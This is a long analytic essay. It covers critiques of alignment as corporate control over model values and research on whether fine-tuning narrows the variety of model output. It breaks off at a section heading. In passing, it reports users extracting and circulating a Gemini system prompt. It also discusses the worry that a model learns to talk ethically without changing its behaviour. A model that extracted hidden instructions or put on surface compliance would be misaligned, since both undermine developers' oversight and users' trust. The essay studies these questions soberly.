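Removing goblins from ChatGPT's metaphors looks like ordinary quality assurance, because users had complained and few people needed them. But a company could use the same rewards, filters and hidden instructions to discourage a political opinion, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Hristova and colleagues are referring to this wider power when they define alignment as a set of technological and political mechanisms that "impose a normative model of morality".

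Critics argue, roughly, that whoever corrects a model influences what hundreds of millions of people read when they ask a question. They say words such as "quality" and "safety" make a choice about values sound technical, which discourages people outside the company from arguing about it.

### Discipline and control

Much of the critics' vocabulary comes from two French philosophers. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Michel Foucault described how schools, armies and hospitals came to govern people by measuring them against a norm. A school examination marks every pupil on the same questions and ranks the pupils, so each knows how far he falls short.

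Gilles Deleuze thought that discipline was giving way to another kind of power, control. In his essay "Postscript on the Societies of Control", he compared discipline to a mould and control to a mould that keeps changing shape while the material is inside. Employees in continuing education, for example, never finish their training the way pupils finish school.

Critics have applied these ideas to a developer's two main tools. A benchmark works like Foucault's examination, since every model answers the same questions and receives a mark and a rank. Some benchmarks are human examinations, such as the American bar exam. Reinforcement learning works more like Deleuze's control, because it has no answer key and the developer can keep adjusting the model as new judgments come in. OpenAI's frequent updates to GPT-4o fit this description well.

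The match is slightly oversimplified, because benchmarks also change, as AA-Omniscience did when Artificial Analysis dropped the easy questions, and developers use benchmark scores to decide what to adjust next. But Deleuze's idea captures something that "quality assurance" leaves out. A factory inspects a product against a specification and ships it, whereas a chatbot company can change both the product and the specification after people have come to rely on them.

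Both philosophers were writing about people. The pupil Foucault describes learns to watch himself because he cares about his marks, and a model has no such reason. Anyone who applies their ideas to models therefore has to explain who is being controlled.

### Correction as care

Foucault also described a gentler kind of power, which he called pastoral. A pastor guides people for their own good and needs to know their thoughts to do so. They experience his power as care, and may not recognise it as power.

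In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (iatrogenesis is harm caused by treatment), the forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026) argues that Constitutional AI puts the model in the position of a pastor's flock. Fukui compares the model's criticism of its own drafts to confession, and its resulting behaviour to obedience that has become part of a person's character. On this view, the developer forbids harmful answers and also forms a model that "wants" to avoid them.

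The comparison with confession is strained because a penitent tells the priest something the priest did not know, while Constitutional AI only requires the model to criticize a draft that the developer can already read. Fukui also claims that a model trained this way cannot object to its constraints, because the objection would itself break them. That doesn't follow, since a rule against helping people make weapons does not forbid criticizing the rule, and a developer could reward a model for pointing out bad rules.

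Fukui's clinical starting point is more persuasive. He has treated sexual offenders who learned to explain why their actions were wrong, which met the treatment programme's requirements, while the conditions for another offence stayed the same. Correction might likewise teach a model to talk well about ethics without changing much else. Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice against dialect in models that gave polite answers, which fits this worry.

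Fukui concedes that models have no motives, no continuity over time and no bodies to suffer the consequences. If so, the method may be unreliable, but it seems to oppress no one unless it also affects people.

### How optimization defines good writing

In *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, Hua and Raley (2026) focus on the scores that training raises. Hua works at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, and Raley is a literary scholar. They use the term "optimization culture" for the belief that value consists only of measurable improvement on predefined scales.

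They follow this belief through each stage of a model's production. Pretraining gives the most weight to common wording, and cautious sampling settings make unusual wording rarer still. Reward models score outputs based on raters' preferences, and benchmarks rank models by performance. Several procedures have therefore already penalized a strange sentence before anyone asks whether it is good.

The penalty that keeps a fine-tuned model close to its predecessor adds to this effect, because it is much larger for some changes than for others. Suppose the earlier model gave an unusual answer a probability of 1 per cent. Removing that answer and sharing its probability among the others adds only 0.01 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Raising another answer from one in a million to 50 per cent adds about 6.2. Fine-tuning can therefore easily remove rare answers, but it can hardly introduce answers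 that the earlier model almost never gave.

Hua and Raley compare reward models to the schools and academies that once decided which varieties of a language were correct. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that such institutions passed off the usage of dominant groups as proper. But people could argue with a schoolmaster or an editor, as they cannot with a loss function, and over time some of them won, which is how everyday languages became literary ones.

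This somewhat overstates how easily people could challenge a schoolmaster's corrections. Few provincial children won an argument about their accent, and the appeals that Hua and Raley admire often took generations. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of users' complaints. People cannot appeal to a reward model, but they can appeal to the company that trains it, which decides whether to listen.

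Hua and Raley's main example is a story about unicorns. In 2019, GPT-2 continued an opening about a herd in the Andes with a mock news report on a four-horned species. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 responded to the same opening by explaining that unicorns are mythological and that there is no scientific evidence of them. Hua and Raley conclude that the mathematics of alignment cannot distinguish an invented unicorn from an invented legal citation.

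That conclusion goes too far. A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so it can learn to score unicorns higher in a story and lower in a legal brief. The opening read like a news report and contained no request for fiction, so Claude had to infer what the user wanted. Its answer would disappoint a reader of experimental prose but suit someone checking a rumour.

A standard can also take hold without anyone choosing it. In *LLM, Inc*, Hull (2024) describes the "implicit normativity" of language models, especially those trained with RLHF. He connects it to the philosopher Jacques Derrida's point that language must be repeatable and intelligible in indefinitely many other contexts. This suggests a problem with ratings, because a rater approves a phrase in one conversation and the model then repeats it in others the rater never considered, as with OpenAI's goblins. If unstated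 norms can spread this way, a company's specification will not list every norm its model follows.

### The user as the target

Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that the real target of alignment is the person using the model. For example, when a model refuses to give instructions for making a nerve agent, the refusal limits what the user can do. The company may call this making the model harmless, although the model was not going to make a nerve agent itself. Lazar adds that the relation between a person and a chatbot is, so far, really a relation between that person and the company's staff.

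In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar defines power over someone as the ability to significantly affect that person's interests, options, beliefs or desires when the person can't do the same in return. A chatbot company has some power of this kind. Lazar asks whether such power is used for justified ends, through legitimate procedures, and by people with the authority to use it. He does not want to abolish it.

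The refusal about the nerve agent easily passes the first test. It does less well on the other two because a private company wrote the rule, applied it and hears any complaints. Lazar calls it "unsustainable" that researchers and engineers at for-profit companies decide how vast populations are governed.

His claim about users fits refusals better than the correction of mistakes. If fine-tuning teaches a model to stop inventing birthdays, someone who asks for a birthday gets more of what he wanted, and "control" seems the wrong word for that. The charge of control is strongest on disputed subjects. When a developer changes how a model describes abortion or gun laws, the user still gets an answer and may come away with a different belief, but can't easily tell that anything has changed.

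### The developers' case

Developers can reply that an uncorrected model also follows a standard, that of its training text. They also cannot simply defer to users' choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, warns that a system trained on those choices may not benefit users and may harm society.

According to the report, there must at least be limits on what users can get a system to do to other people, and several writers have drawn these limits from John Stuart Mill's harm principle. Under this principle, people could use AI however they wished as long as they did not harm others.

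This principle justifies much less correction than developers carry out. It covers nerve agents, and probably false accusations of murder, but not goblins, stock openings or a neutral tone in political answers. Developers mostly have to justify those corrections by what customers want. Customer preference is a good reason to remove "Certainly!", since users who miss it can ask for it back, but a weaker reason to choose a political tone, because most customers will never know what the alternative was.

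A published standard at least gives critics something specific to cite, as Steven Adler did with the Model Spec after an OpenAI update made its model flatter users. Written standards also have some effect on models. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, cites several studies in which explicit statements of values reduced unsafe outputs, but it also describes models that remained unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety instructions.

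Publishing a standard does not give the public any say in it. Lawfare reports that employees of the laboratories write most of these documents, with some outside consultation. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and the law professor Aziz Huq objects that the word implies public mechanisms that do not exist in this case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Aziz Huq explores issues of AI alignment*, he thinks the companies benefit from the confusion, but he accepts that they may be sincere.

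### What "control" adds to "editing"

Newspaper editors also enforce standards that their readers did not choose. If that is all "control" means, the word adds little except disapproval. The critics have three better arguments, about concentration, scale and secrecy.

Someone can accept editing and still object to concentrating control over it. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) accepts content moderation but objects to leaving it entirely to developers without wider social oversight. It objects partly because a company may not employ anyone with the knowledge a decision requires. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that current methods mostly reproduce the preferences of "a narrow reference group" and give already influential institutions more control over what counts as knowledge.

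Competition weakens this objection. Grok, Claude and ChatGPT follow visibly different rules, and anyone with the skill and equipment can fine-tune an open-weight model. Hua and Raley reply that open models face the same pressure from leaderboards and shared conventions. But pressure that arises because many developers want a high rank is different from a decision by one company, and giving the public a vote inside that company would not remove the pressure.

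The argument from scale seems stronger. An editor's decision affects one publication, and a rejected writer can try another, but OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT more flattering changed the default model for users everywhere. Newspaper readers also all see the same page, so they can discuss a slant and complain about it. Each chatbot user sees only their own conversations, and a slant may be noticeable only across thousands of them.

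Secrecy makes this worse, though it is the problem companies could most easily fix. Hua and Raley reproduce a system prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro that users extracted and circulated in March 2026. It tells the model to mirror the user's tone and humour, to balance empathy with candour, and not to feign personal experiences or feelings. These instructions are ordinary, but it is troubling that users had to extract them, because they would have had no other way to find worse ones.

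The word "control" is therefore useful if it draws attention to whether people affected by a standard can find out about it and get it changed. It is less useful as a name for everything developers correct.

### Whose values appear in the text

The critics' case also depends on whose norms the models reflect. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of GPT-3 between June and October 2021, before OpenAI had fine-tuned it extensively. The researchers, who together had ties to ten countries, chose laws, speeches and philosophical works from cultures they knew. They had GPT-3 summarise each English text six times and each text in another language ten to twelve times.

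The clearest example is a passage from an Australian firearms law that described gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety. In one summary, this became a warning that the law would eventually lead to confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense", and a call for Australians to ask their representatives to vote against it. In other cases, Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal became an argument for immigration control, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminism became dating advice based on fixed ideas of men and women. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because many countries had already negotiated the wording.

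Johnson and colleagues attribute the changes to the training text, 93 per cent of which was in English. It contained about 181 billion English words and 190 million Chinese ones. They defend their use of illustrative examples by comparing it to beachcombing, and argue that a shift in even one output out of six can matter when many people use a system. Such examples are a reasonable way to find a problem, but they do not indicate how often values changed. The prompt may also have contributed, since one of the two templates was "TL;DR", an abbreviation that often introduces a blunt personal summary on internet forums.

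Even with these limits, the study counts against the view that less correction would mean less bias. The model had received little correction when it turned an Australian law into an American campaign message, so fine-tuning can't be responsible for most of what went wrong.

The comparison in Nina Beguš's *Experimental Narratives* (2023) is more informative about the effect of later training. Beguš gave people and models short prompts based on the myth of Pygmalion, in which a sculptor falls in love with his statue. In each story, a human had to create an artificial human, and either the creator or someone else had to fall in love with it. She collected 250 stories from people and 80 from models, including ChatGPT and Llama.

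Pohl reports in an article for the University of California that early versions of ChatGPT did not indicate whether the characters in their stories were male or female. A quarter of the stories by newer models such as GPT-4 included same-sex love, compared with 7 per cent of those by people. Beguš concludes that technologists' choices during alignment can override the values in the training data.

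This is probably right, but the numbers are small. The models wrote only 80 stories, so a quarter of the newer models' stories is at most 20. The newer models may also have had different pretraining data, and the 250 people were not a sample of the training text. A direct test would compare a base model with its fine-tuned version on the same prompts.

If Beguš is right, fine-tuning moved the stories away from what people usually write and toward a social norm of inclusion. Some readers will welcome this and others will call it propaganda. A love story between a man and a woman isn't an error, so developers can't describe the change simply as removing errors.

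### Rules in sixteen languages

A rule may also work differently in different languages. In a companion paper, also titled *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), Fukui reports 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. Each placed ten characters, all run by a language model, in a residential facility for a week under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the scenario progressed from minor friction to sexual coercion and the punishment of anyone who resisted.

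Some of the characters received an additional instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse to take part in coercion and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui varied how many of the ten received it. Software then counted private monologue, sexual content and protective speech, mostly by searching for keywords, and combined the standardised counts into two scores:

pathology = monologue + sexual content − protective speech

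dissociation = monologue + protective speech − sexual content

In the first study, giving the instruction to more characters lowered the pathology score by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. In the second, with 1,174 simulations, the instruction lowered the score in eight languages and raised it or had no clear effect in the other eight. The dissociation score rose in 15 of the 16 languages. Fukui takes this to mean that the characters talked about protecting people while withdrawing into themselves.

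The dissociation result is much less alarming than its name suggests, because a high score can mean that the instruction worked. Suppose protective speech rose by one standard deviation, sexual content fell by one, and monologue stayed the same, exactly as intended. The pathology score would fall by two and the dissociation score would rise by two.

The reversal in Japanese is more interesting, though the evidence for it is not very strong. The instruction was in English in every condition, so the Japanese characters had to follow a rule in a foreign language. When Fukui repeated the test with three families of models, the benefit in English appeared in all of them but the harm in Japanese did not. The abstract also describes all four studies as preregistered, meaning that the plan was recorded in advance, but the text lists registrations only for the last three, not for the first, in which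 Fukui discovered the reversal.

These experiments tested a system prompt on models that were already fine-tuned, so they can't establish whose values fine-tuning favours. But they give developers good reason not to assume that a rule tested in English will work everywhere.

Fukui's other paper compares a filter that the characters knew about with one that silently removed what they wrote. The pathology score was higher with the hidden filter in seven of eight combinations of model and language. This is weak evidence about people, since human users can become suspicious, complain or leave.

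### Who the raters are

Complaints about raters are more common than figures on them. Johnson and colleagues cite PALMS, an early OpenAI project to fine-tune models toward chosen values, in which 77 per cent of the raters were white and 74 per cent were US citizens. Hua and Raley suspect a more general bias toward educated, institutional, English-speaking tastes. But Johnson and colleagues also note that low-cost raters in Nigeria have influenced the English that models write, so raters' norms are not always American.

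Whether this matters depends on what the raters are supposed to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, raters extend the designers' judgment to more answers than the designers could check. In the evidence role, they provide independent evidence about some fact, such as what people in a community find offensive. In the authority role, they have the authority to decide what the model should do.

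If raters only apply the company's judgment, their nationality matters little as long as they follow its rules correctly, and complaints should go to whoever wrote the rules. If their ratings are evidence about what offends people in Lagos, the company needs raters who know Lagos. If raters have authority of their own, somebody has to explain why these particular people should decide for everyone else, and their being hired through a market for cheap contract work is a weak reason.

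Companies have not always been clear about which role they intend. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, quote Anthropic researchers who mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". The Anthropic researchers said they were testing a training method and did not want to prescribe what the words meant. That is defensible for an experiment, but in a product it would leave an important decision to people who may not know they are making it.

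Written criteria don't necessarily solve this. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also quote the instruction given to a model that judged answers in place of people. The model was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. A wise person is sometimes impolite, and the instruction doesn't specify which quality takes priority.

The demographic figures also do not show how much the choice of raters affects the model. To find out, a developer would have to train copies of one model on ratings from different groups and compare the results.

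### Standards from outside the laboratory

Neither RLHF nor Constitutional AI determines who should set the standard. As *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out, a developer could take a list of principles from ethical theory or ask everyone affected to write one, and the training would work the same way.

The US government has tried to influence the standard through its purchases. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can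 readily find out about them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

Guidance from the White House budget office followed in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It relies largely on documents that vendors supply, such as acceptable-use policies and model descriptions, and on a way for users to report bad answers. The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. Critics of the companies could support this disclosure provision because it addresses secrecy, whatever they think of the rest of the order.

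The order cites a real failure, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. The invented publishing lists that Heuser found are a similar fault in text. A rule favouring historical accuracy would count against both. But the order's idea of neutrality is not neutral, because it singles out one side's commitments as dogma. Johnson and colleagues' results also give no reason to expect a model to become neutral if developers stopped adding values to it. If a company's influence over answers is a kind of control, so is a government's use of its spending to change them.

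Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that federal contracts require models trained on constitutions from a special Council. Developers could decline the contracts or sell other models elsewhere, but the proposal predicts that few would give up such lucrative business and assumes that large private customers would adopt the same standards. The Council's constitutions could then become the norm for the whole market even though adopting them is formally voluntary, so it matters who appoints the Council.

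For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, working with Anthropic, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

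Following the participants' principles did not make the model noticeably worse, which removes one excuse for excluding the public. The experiment is less conclusive about legitimacy, because all the participants were American, the researchers had to combine and reword their statements, and Anthropic could still choose whether to use the result. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about what the public wants but had no authority over its products.

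Peter and Devlin prefer many standards to one better-chosen one. They propose decentralising alignment through context, pluralism and participation, so that different communities could have models that suit them. This would avoid choosing between Australian and American views of guns, but it would not help when one community's standard permits something that harms another. *Prompt Governance?* reports several studies suggesting that models follow predefined values, such as helpfulness, more reliably than user-defined ones. A community that writes its own rules may therefore get a model that still partly follows the company's.

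## Whether correction makes model text more uniform

A community that writes its own rules may still get text much like everyone else's if correction itself narrows what a model produces. Critics of bland text often suspect that it does, which would mean that developers who remove abuse and invented facts are also producing the conventional prose these critics dislike. There is good evidence that fine-tuned models produce less varied text than base models. It is less clear which part of the training is responsible, or whether reducing errors has to reduce variety.

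### Models before and after fine-tuning

The simplest test is to give a base model and its fine-tuned version the same task and compare the spread of their outputs. Kirk and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2024. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), the study found that RLHF reduced the variety of outputs compared with fine-tuning on example answers alone.

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. In one experiment, each model invented customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers came from many countries and included all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The chat model's customers were American, Chinese or occasionally Mexican, included only six of the types, and were nearly all women. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the base model's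 reviews ranged from −0.75 to 0.97, while the chat model's were almost all close to +1.

In another experiment, the models continued the words "Grace Hopper was". The chat model's accounts of Hopper, a computing pioneer, fell into four clusters, while the base model's were scattered. Mohammadi then cut one of the chat model's accounts short and started its next sentence with "She was not". The model first gave Hopper's age at her death in 1992 as 114, although the passage already included her birth year, 1906, and soon returned to its usual biography.

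Mohammadi blames RLHF, but the chat version was also fine-tuned on example answers, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers can separate them when a developer publishes the model from each stage of training, as the developers of Tülu 3 did. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the 70-billion-parameter version continue poems. They scored variety as 100 per cent minus the average similarity between the embeddings of poems written for the same prompt. The score fell from 45.4 per cent for the base model to 20.8 after fine-tuning on example answers, and to 10.8 after training on preferences. Each stage roughly halved the variety, but most of the drop in points came from fine-tuning on example answers.

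Some of a base model's variety is not worth keeping. A poem that wanders off the subject or turns into an advertisement raises the score because it is very different from the other poems. Zhang and colleagues accept that a model can't follow instructions without the first stage, so 45.4 per cent is a reference point, not a target. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu used different models to simulate populations in two areas where psychologists have detailed human data, and no model, corrected or not, was as diverse as people.

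Fine-tuning on examples doesn't always make a model's output more uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for the texts they are supposed to match. It also reports that such training can bring output closer to the right level of variety by increasing or reducing it, depending on the model and the dataset. Training on preferences tends to do worse at preserving variety, and according to the same paper, collecting more preferences doesn't solve the problem.

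*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through their training and attributed the loss of diversity to the models' weights, not to their writing out intermediate steps before answering. Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning should therefore not be enough to restore variety.

### Similar answers from rival companies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that models from rival companies give strikingly similar answers. If correction only pulled each model toward its own developer's tastes, these models ought to drift apart. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. They compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is close to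 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

When a single model answered the same request several times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from a Chinese and an American company, and their advertisements for a phone case shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, but this is weaker evidence of similarity between models because both come from the same company.

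No single developer's fine-tuning can explain why models from different companies produce similar text. Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text that other models generated.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities were not properly compared. The original study compared them with pairs of answers to different requests, which score about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and a format, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. The typical pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. In the original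 study, 61.2 per cent of pairs answering the same request scored above 0.8. High scores are therefore two to three times as common as different ideas would produce, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with 0.11 suggests.

The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example, the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues said the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to.

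| Answers | River | Weaver |
|---|---|---|
| 2,150 from 43 models in the original study | 90.2% | 3.3% |
| 750 from 15 newer models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 80.5% | 13.6% |

(An answer could contain more than one metaphor.) This refutes the description, but one dominant image makes the answers more uniform than two would. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. Their better objection is that "time" was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, and that nobody has compared the models with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might also choose it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of what the crowdworkers submitted.

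The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* makes milder claims than the sentences its critics quote, and says that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline". We can fairly conclude that models from different companies favour the same responses, and that nobody yet knows how much less varied those responses are than people's.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers fine-tuned base models on examples that included metaphors, but none on the subjects they were studying, and the models' preferred comparisons emerged anyway. Fine-tuning strongly amplified convergence that already existed in a base model, but did not create it where there was none. This would explain why companies that correct their models separately end up with models that favour the same comparisons, because they start from similar text and then exaggerate the same tendencies. However,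 how often a comparison appears in the training text did not by itself predict the convergence, so the preferred comparisons are not simply the most common ones.

### Raters' taste for the familiar

Zhang and colleagues propose a reason why fine-tuning would exaggerate what a base model already favours. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and tend to think it truer. If raters share this taste, they will give conventional answers slightly higher marks than equally good unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and write the reward, leaving out a noise term, as:

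reward = true usefulness + α × log(old probability)

The old probability is the one the base model gives to the answer, which they use as a measure of how familiar it is. The number α is the strength of the bias. The exact solution to RLHF multiplies each old probability by e^(reward ÷ β). The familiarity part of the reward therefore multiplies it by e^(α × log(old probability) ÷ β), which is the old probability raised to the power α ÷ β. Altogether:

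new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × e^(true usefulness ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. If α is zero, γ is 1, and equally useful answers keep their old proportions. An unbiased reward would therefore not change the variety among equally good answers. If α is positive, γ is above 1, and the most familiar answer becomes more likely relative to the rest. Suppose three jokes are equally funny and α equals β, so that γ is 2.

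| Joke | Old probability | Squared | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Joke A was already the most common, and the raters made it even more common, though they found it no funnier than the others. With a power of 4, its share would be 87 per cent. On this account, the raters' approval, which should add a social norm, also strengthens the existing statistical norm.

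To find out whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and were rated equally correct. Raters found the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models supplied the probabilities.

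This is good evidence that raters prefer predictable text, but it doesn't show that the preference is always a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is often predictable, so some of the effect may come from raters choosing clearer, more useful answers.

The estimate also isn't enough to predict how much narrowing to expect. Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If "per token" means an average, as it usually does, the familiarity bonus must be divided by the answer's length. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power would then be about 1.06 rather than 6.7 for a 100-token answer, and the probabilities of the three jokes would hardly change. Typicality bias also can't explain the variety that Tülu 3 lost before preference training began. It is probably one cause among several, which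 is less than the "central role" that Zhang and colleagues claim for it.

Unreliable reward models may be another cause. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared them with the scores of reward models and of models acting as judges. The scores agreed less with the human ratings among answers that people rated about equally. Some drop in agreement is inevitable, because any imperfect judge looks worse when the differences are small. But it still matters for training, because even a small undeserved bonus can multiply an answer's odds, as with OpenAI's goblins.

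A preference for familiar answers fits the similarity between different companies' models better than mistakes of this kind do. The preference would push all the models toward the same answers, whereas the mistakes would narrow each company's model in its own arbitrary direction.

### Recovering variety with a prompt

If fine-tuning has only made the unusual answers improbable, a different request might bring them back. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, asks the model for several answers and an estimate of how probable each one is. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes is something like the range the base model learned.

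Given the opening "Without a goodbye," one model wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the same model wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

In creative writing, the method raised the diversity score to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of an ordinary request. With the version of Tülu 3 that had just finished training on preferences, it retained 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, against 23.8 per cent for an ordinary request. People also noticed the change. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with these averages:

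| Task | One at a time | As a list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for a list achieved nearly all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked GPT-4o for up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers. GPT-4o gave 92.8 per cent of the correct answers when plainly asked for many, but 77.6 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Most of that gap came from putting the instruction in the system prompt, since a plain request placed there produced only 76.3 per cent. Asking for several answers clearly helps, but asking for their probabilities too seems to add much less, except perhaps for poems and stories.

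The basic version of the method also lowered writing quality somewhat, though less for larger models. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Ordinary requests for items such as US states had repeatedly produced California and Texas. With the method, the models named many more of the valid answers and almost no wrong ones.

Rewording a request for a single answer can also make answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts on 12 subjects and 15 models, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the most effective prompts, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, counting only answers whose idea the labelling model could identify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an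 increase that could be due to chance. Some of the new variety therefore seems to be in the wording, as with the rewritten stories, which became more alike even though their vocabulary became richer.

These results show that fine-tuning hides a good deal of variety without destroying it. Users who know what to ask for can recover some of it, but a user who requests one story and accepts it still gets the model's default choices, such as a character named Elara.

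### A theorem about errors and coverage

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a model could, in principle, avoid all errors and still be able to produce every valid output. Avoiding errors alone is easy. They point out that a model that only produced "I am a language model" would never hallucinate.

In their setting, there is an infinite set K of valid texts. The learner doesn't know K, but it knows that K is one of a list of candidate sets, which may be infinitely long. It receives texts drawn at random from K, and after n of them it has to generate new ones. Kalavasis and colleagues define two requirements:

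- **Consistency:** as n grows, the chance that the model is able to output anything invalid, or anything copied from its training examples, falls to zero.
- **Breadth:** as n grows, the chance that the model is able to output every valid text outside its training examples rises to one.

They call a failure of breadth mode collapse. Hallucination, the output of invalid text, is one way to fail at consistency.

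A simple case shows why breadth and consistency conflict. Suppose the texts are whole numbers, and the valid set is either all of them or all but one. After a million examples, the learner has not seen 4,817, which may be the exception or may be valid but rare. To have breadth, the model must be able to output 4,817 in case it is valid, but to be consistent, it must avoid 4,817 in case it isn't. If 4,817 appears later, the learner will know it is valid, but its absence can never prove it invalid, and some other number will always be missing from the examples.

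A cautious learner could output only numbers larger than any in its examples. Once its examples included a number above the exception, it would make no more mistakes, but it would also never produce the smaller valid numbers it had missed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already proved that a strategy that eventually stops making mistakes exists for every countable list of candidates. Their algorithm starts out broad and error-prone, and gives up breadth as it learns.

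Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this sacrifice is usually unavoidable. For most lists of candidates, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can achieve both consistency and breadth. Roughly, if a model achieved both, anyone who could work out which texts it can produce would have identified K. Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that valid examples alone are usually not enough to identify K.

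The result changes if the learner also receives invalid texts labelled as invalid. In the example, the exception eventually appears with its label, and the learner can then exclude it and keep everything else. With negative examples, a learner can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback during fine-tuning could serve as negative examples and reduce hallucinations while limiting mode collapse.

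In the experiments, however, fine-tuning on feedback mostly made models less varied. One likely reason is that raters' choices are not negative examples in the theorem's sense. A rater who prefers one poem to another has not called the second one invalid, but training still makes it less likely.

The theorem proves little about the models that people use. Its definitions concern what a model can output, not how often. A model that compared time to a river 9,999 times in 10,000 would have full breadth if every other valid metaphor had any chance of appearing, and a model that erred once in a billion answers would be inconsistent. A real model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, it always has breadth and never has consistency. The narrowing that researchers measure is a change in frequency, which the theorem doesn't cover.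 The theorem also applies only as the number of examples grows without limit, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much variety would be lost for a given reduction in errors.

### Where variety is a fault

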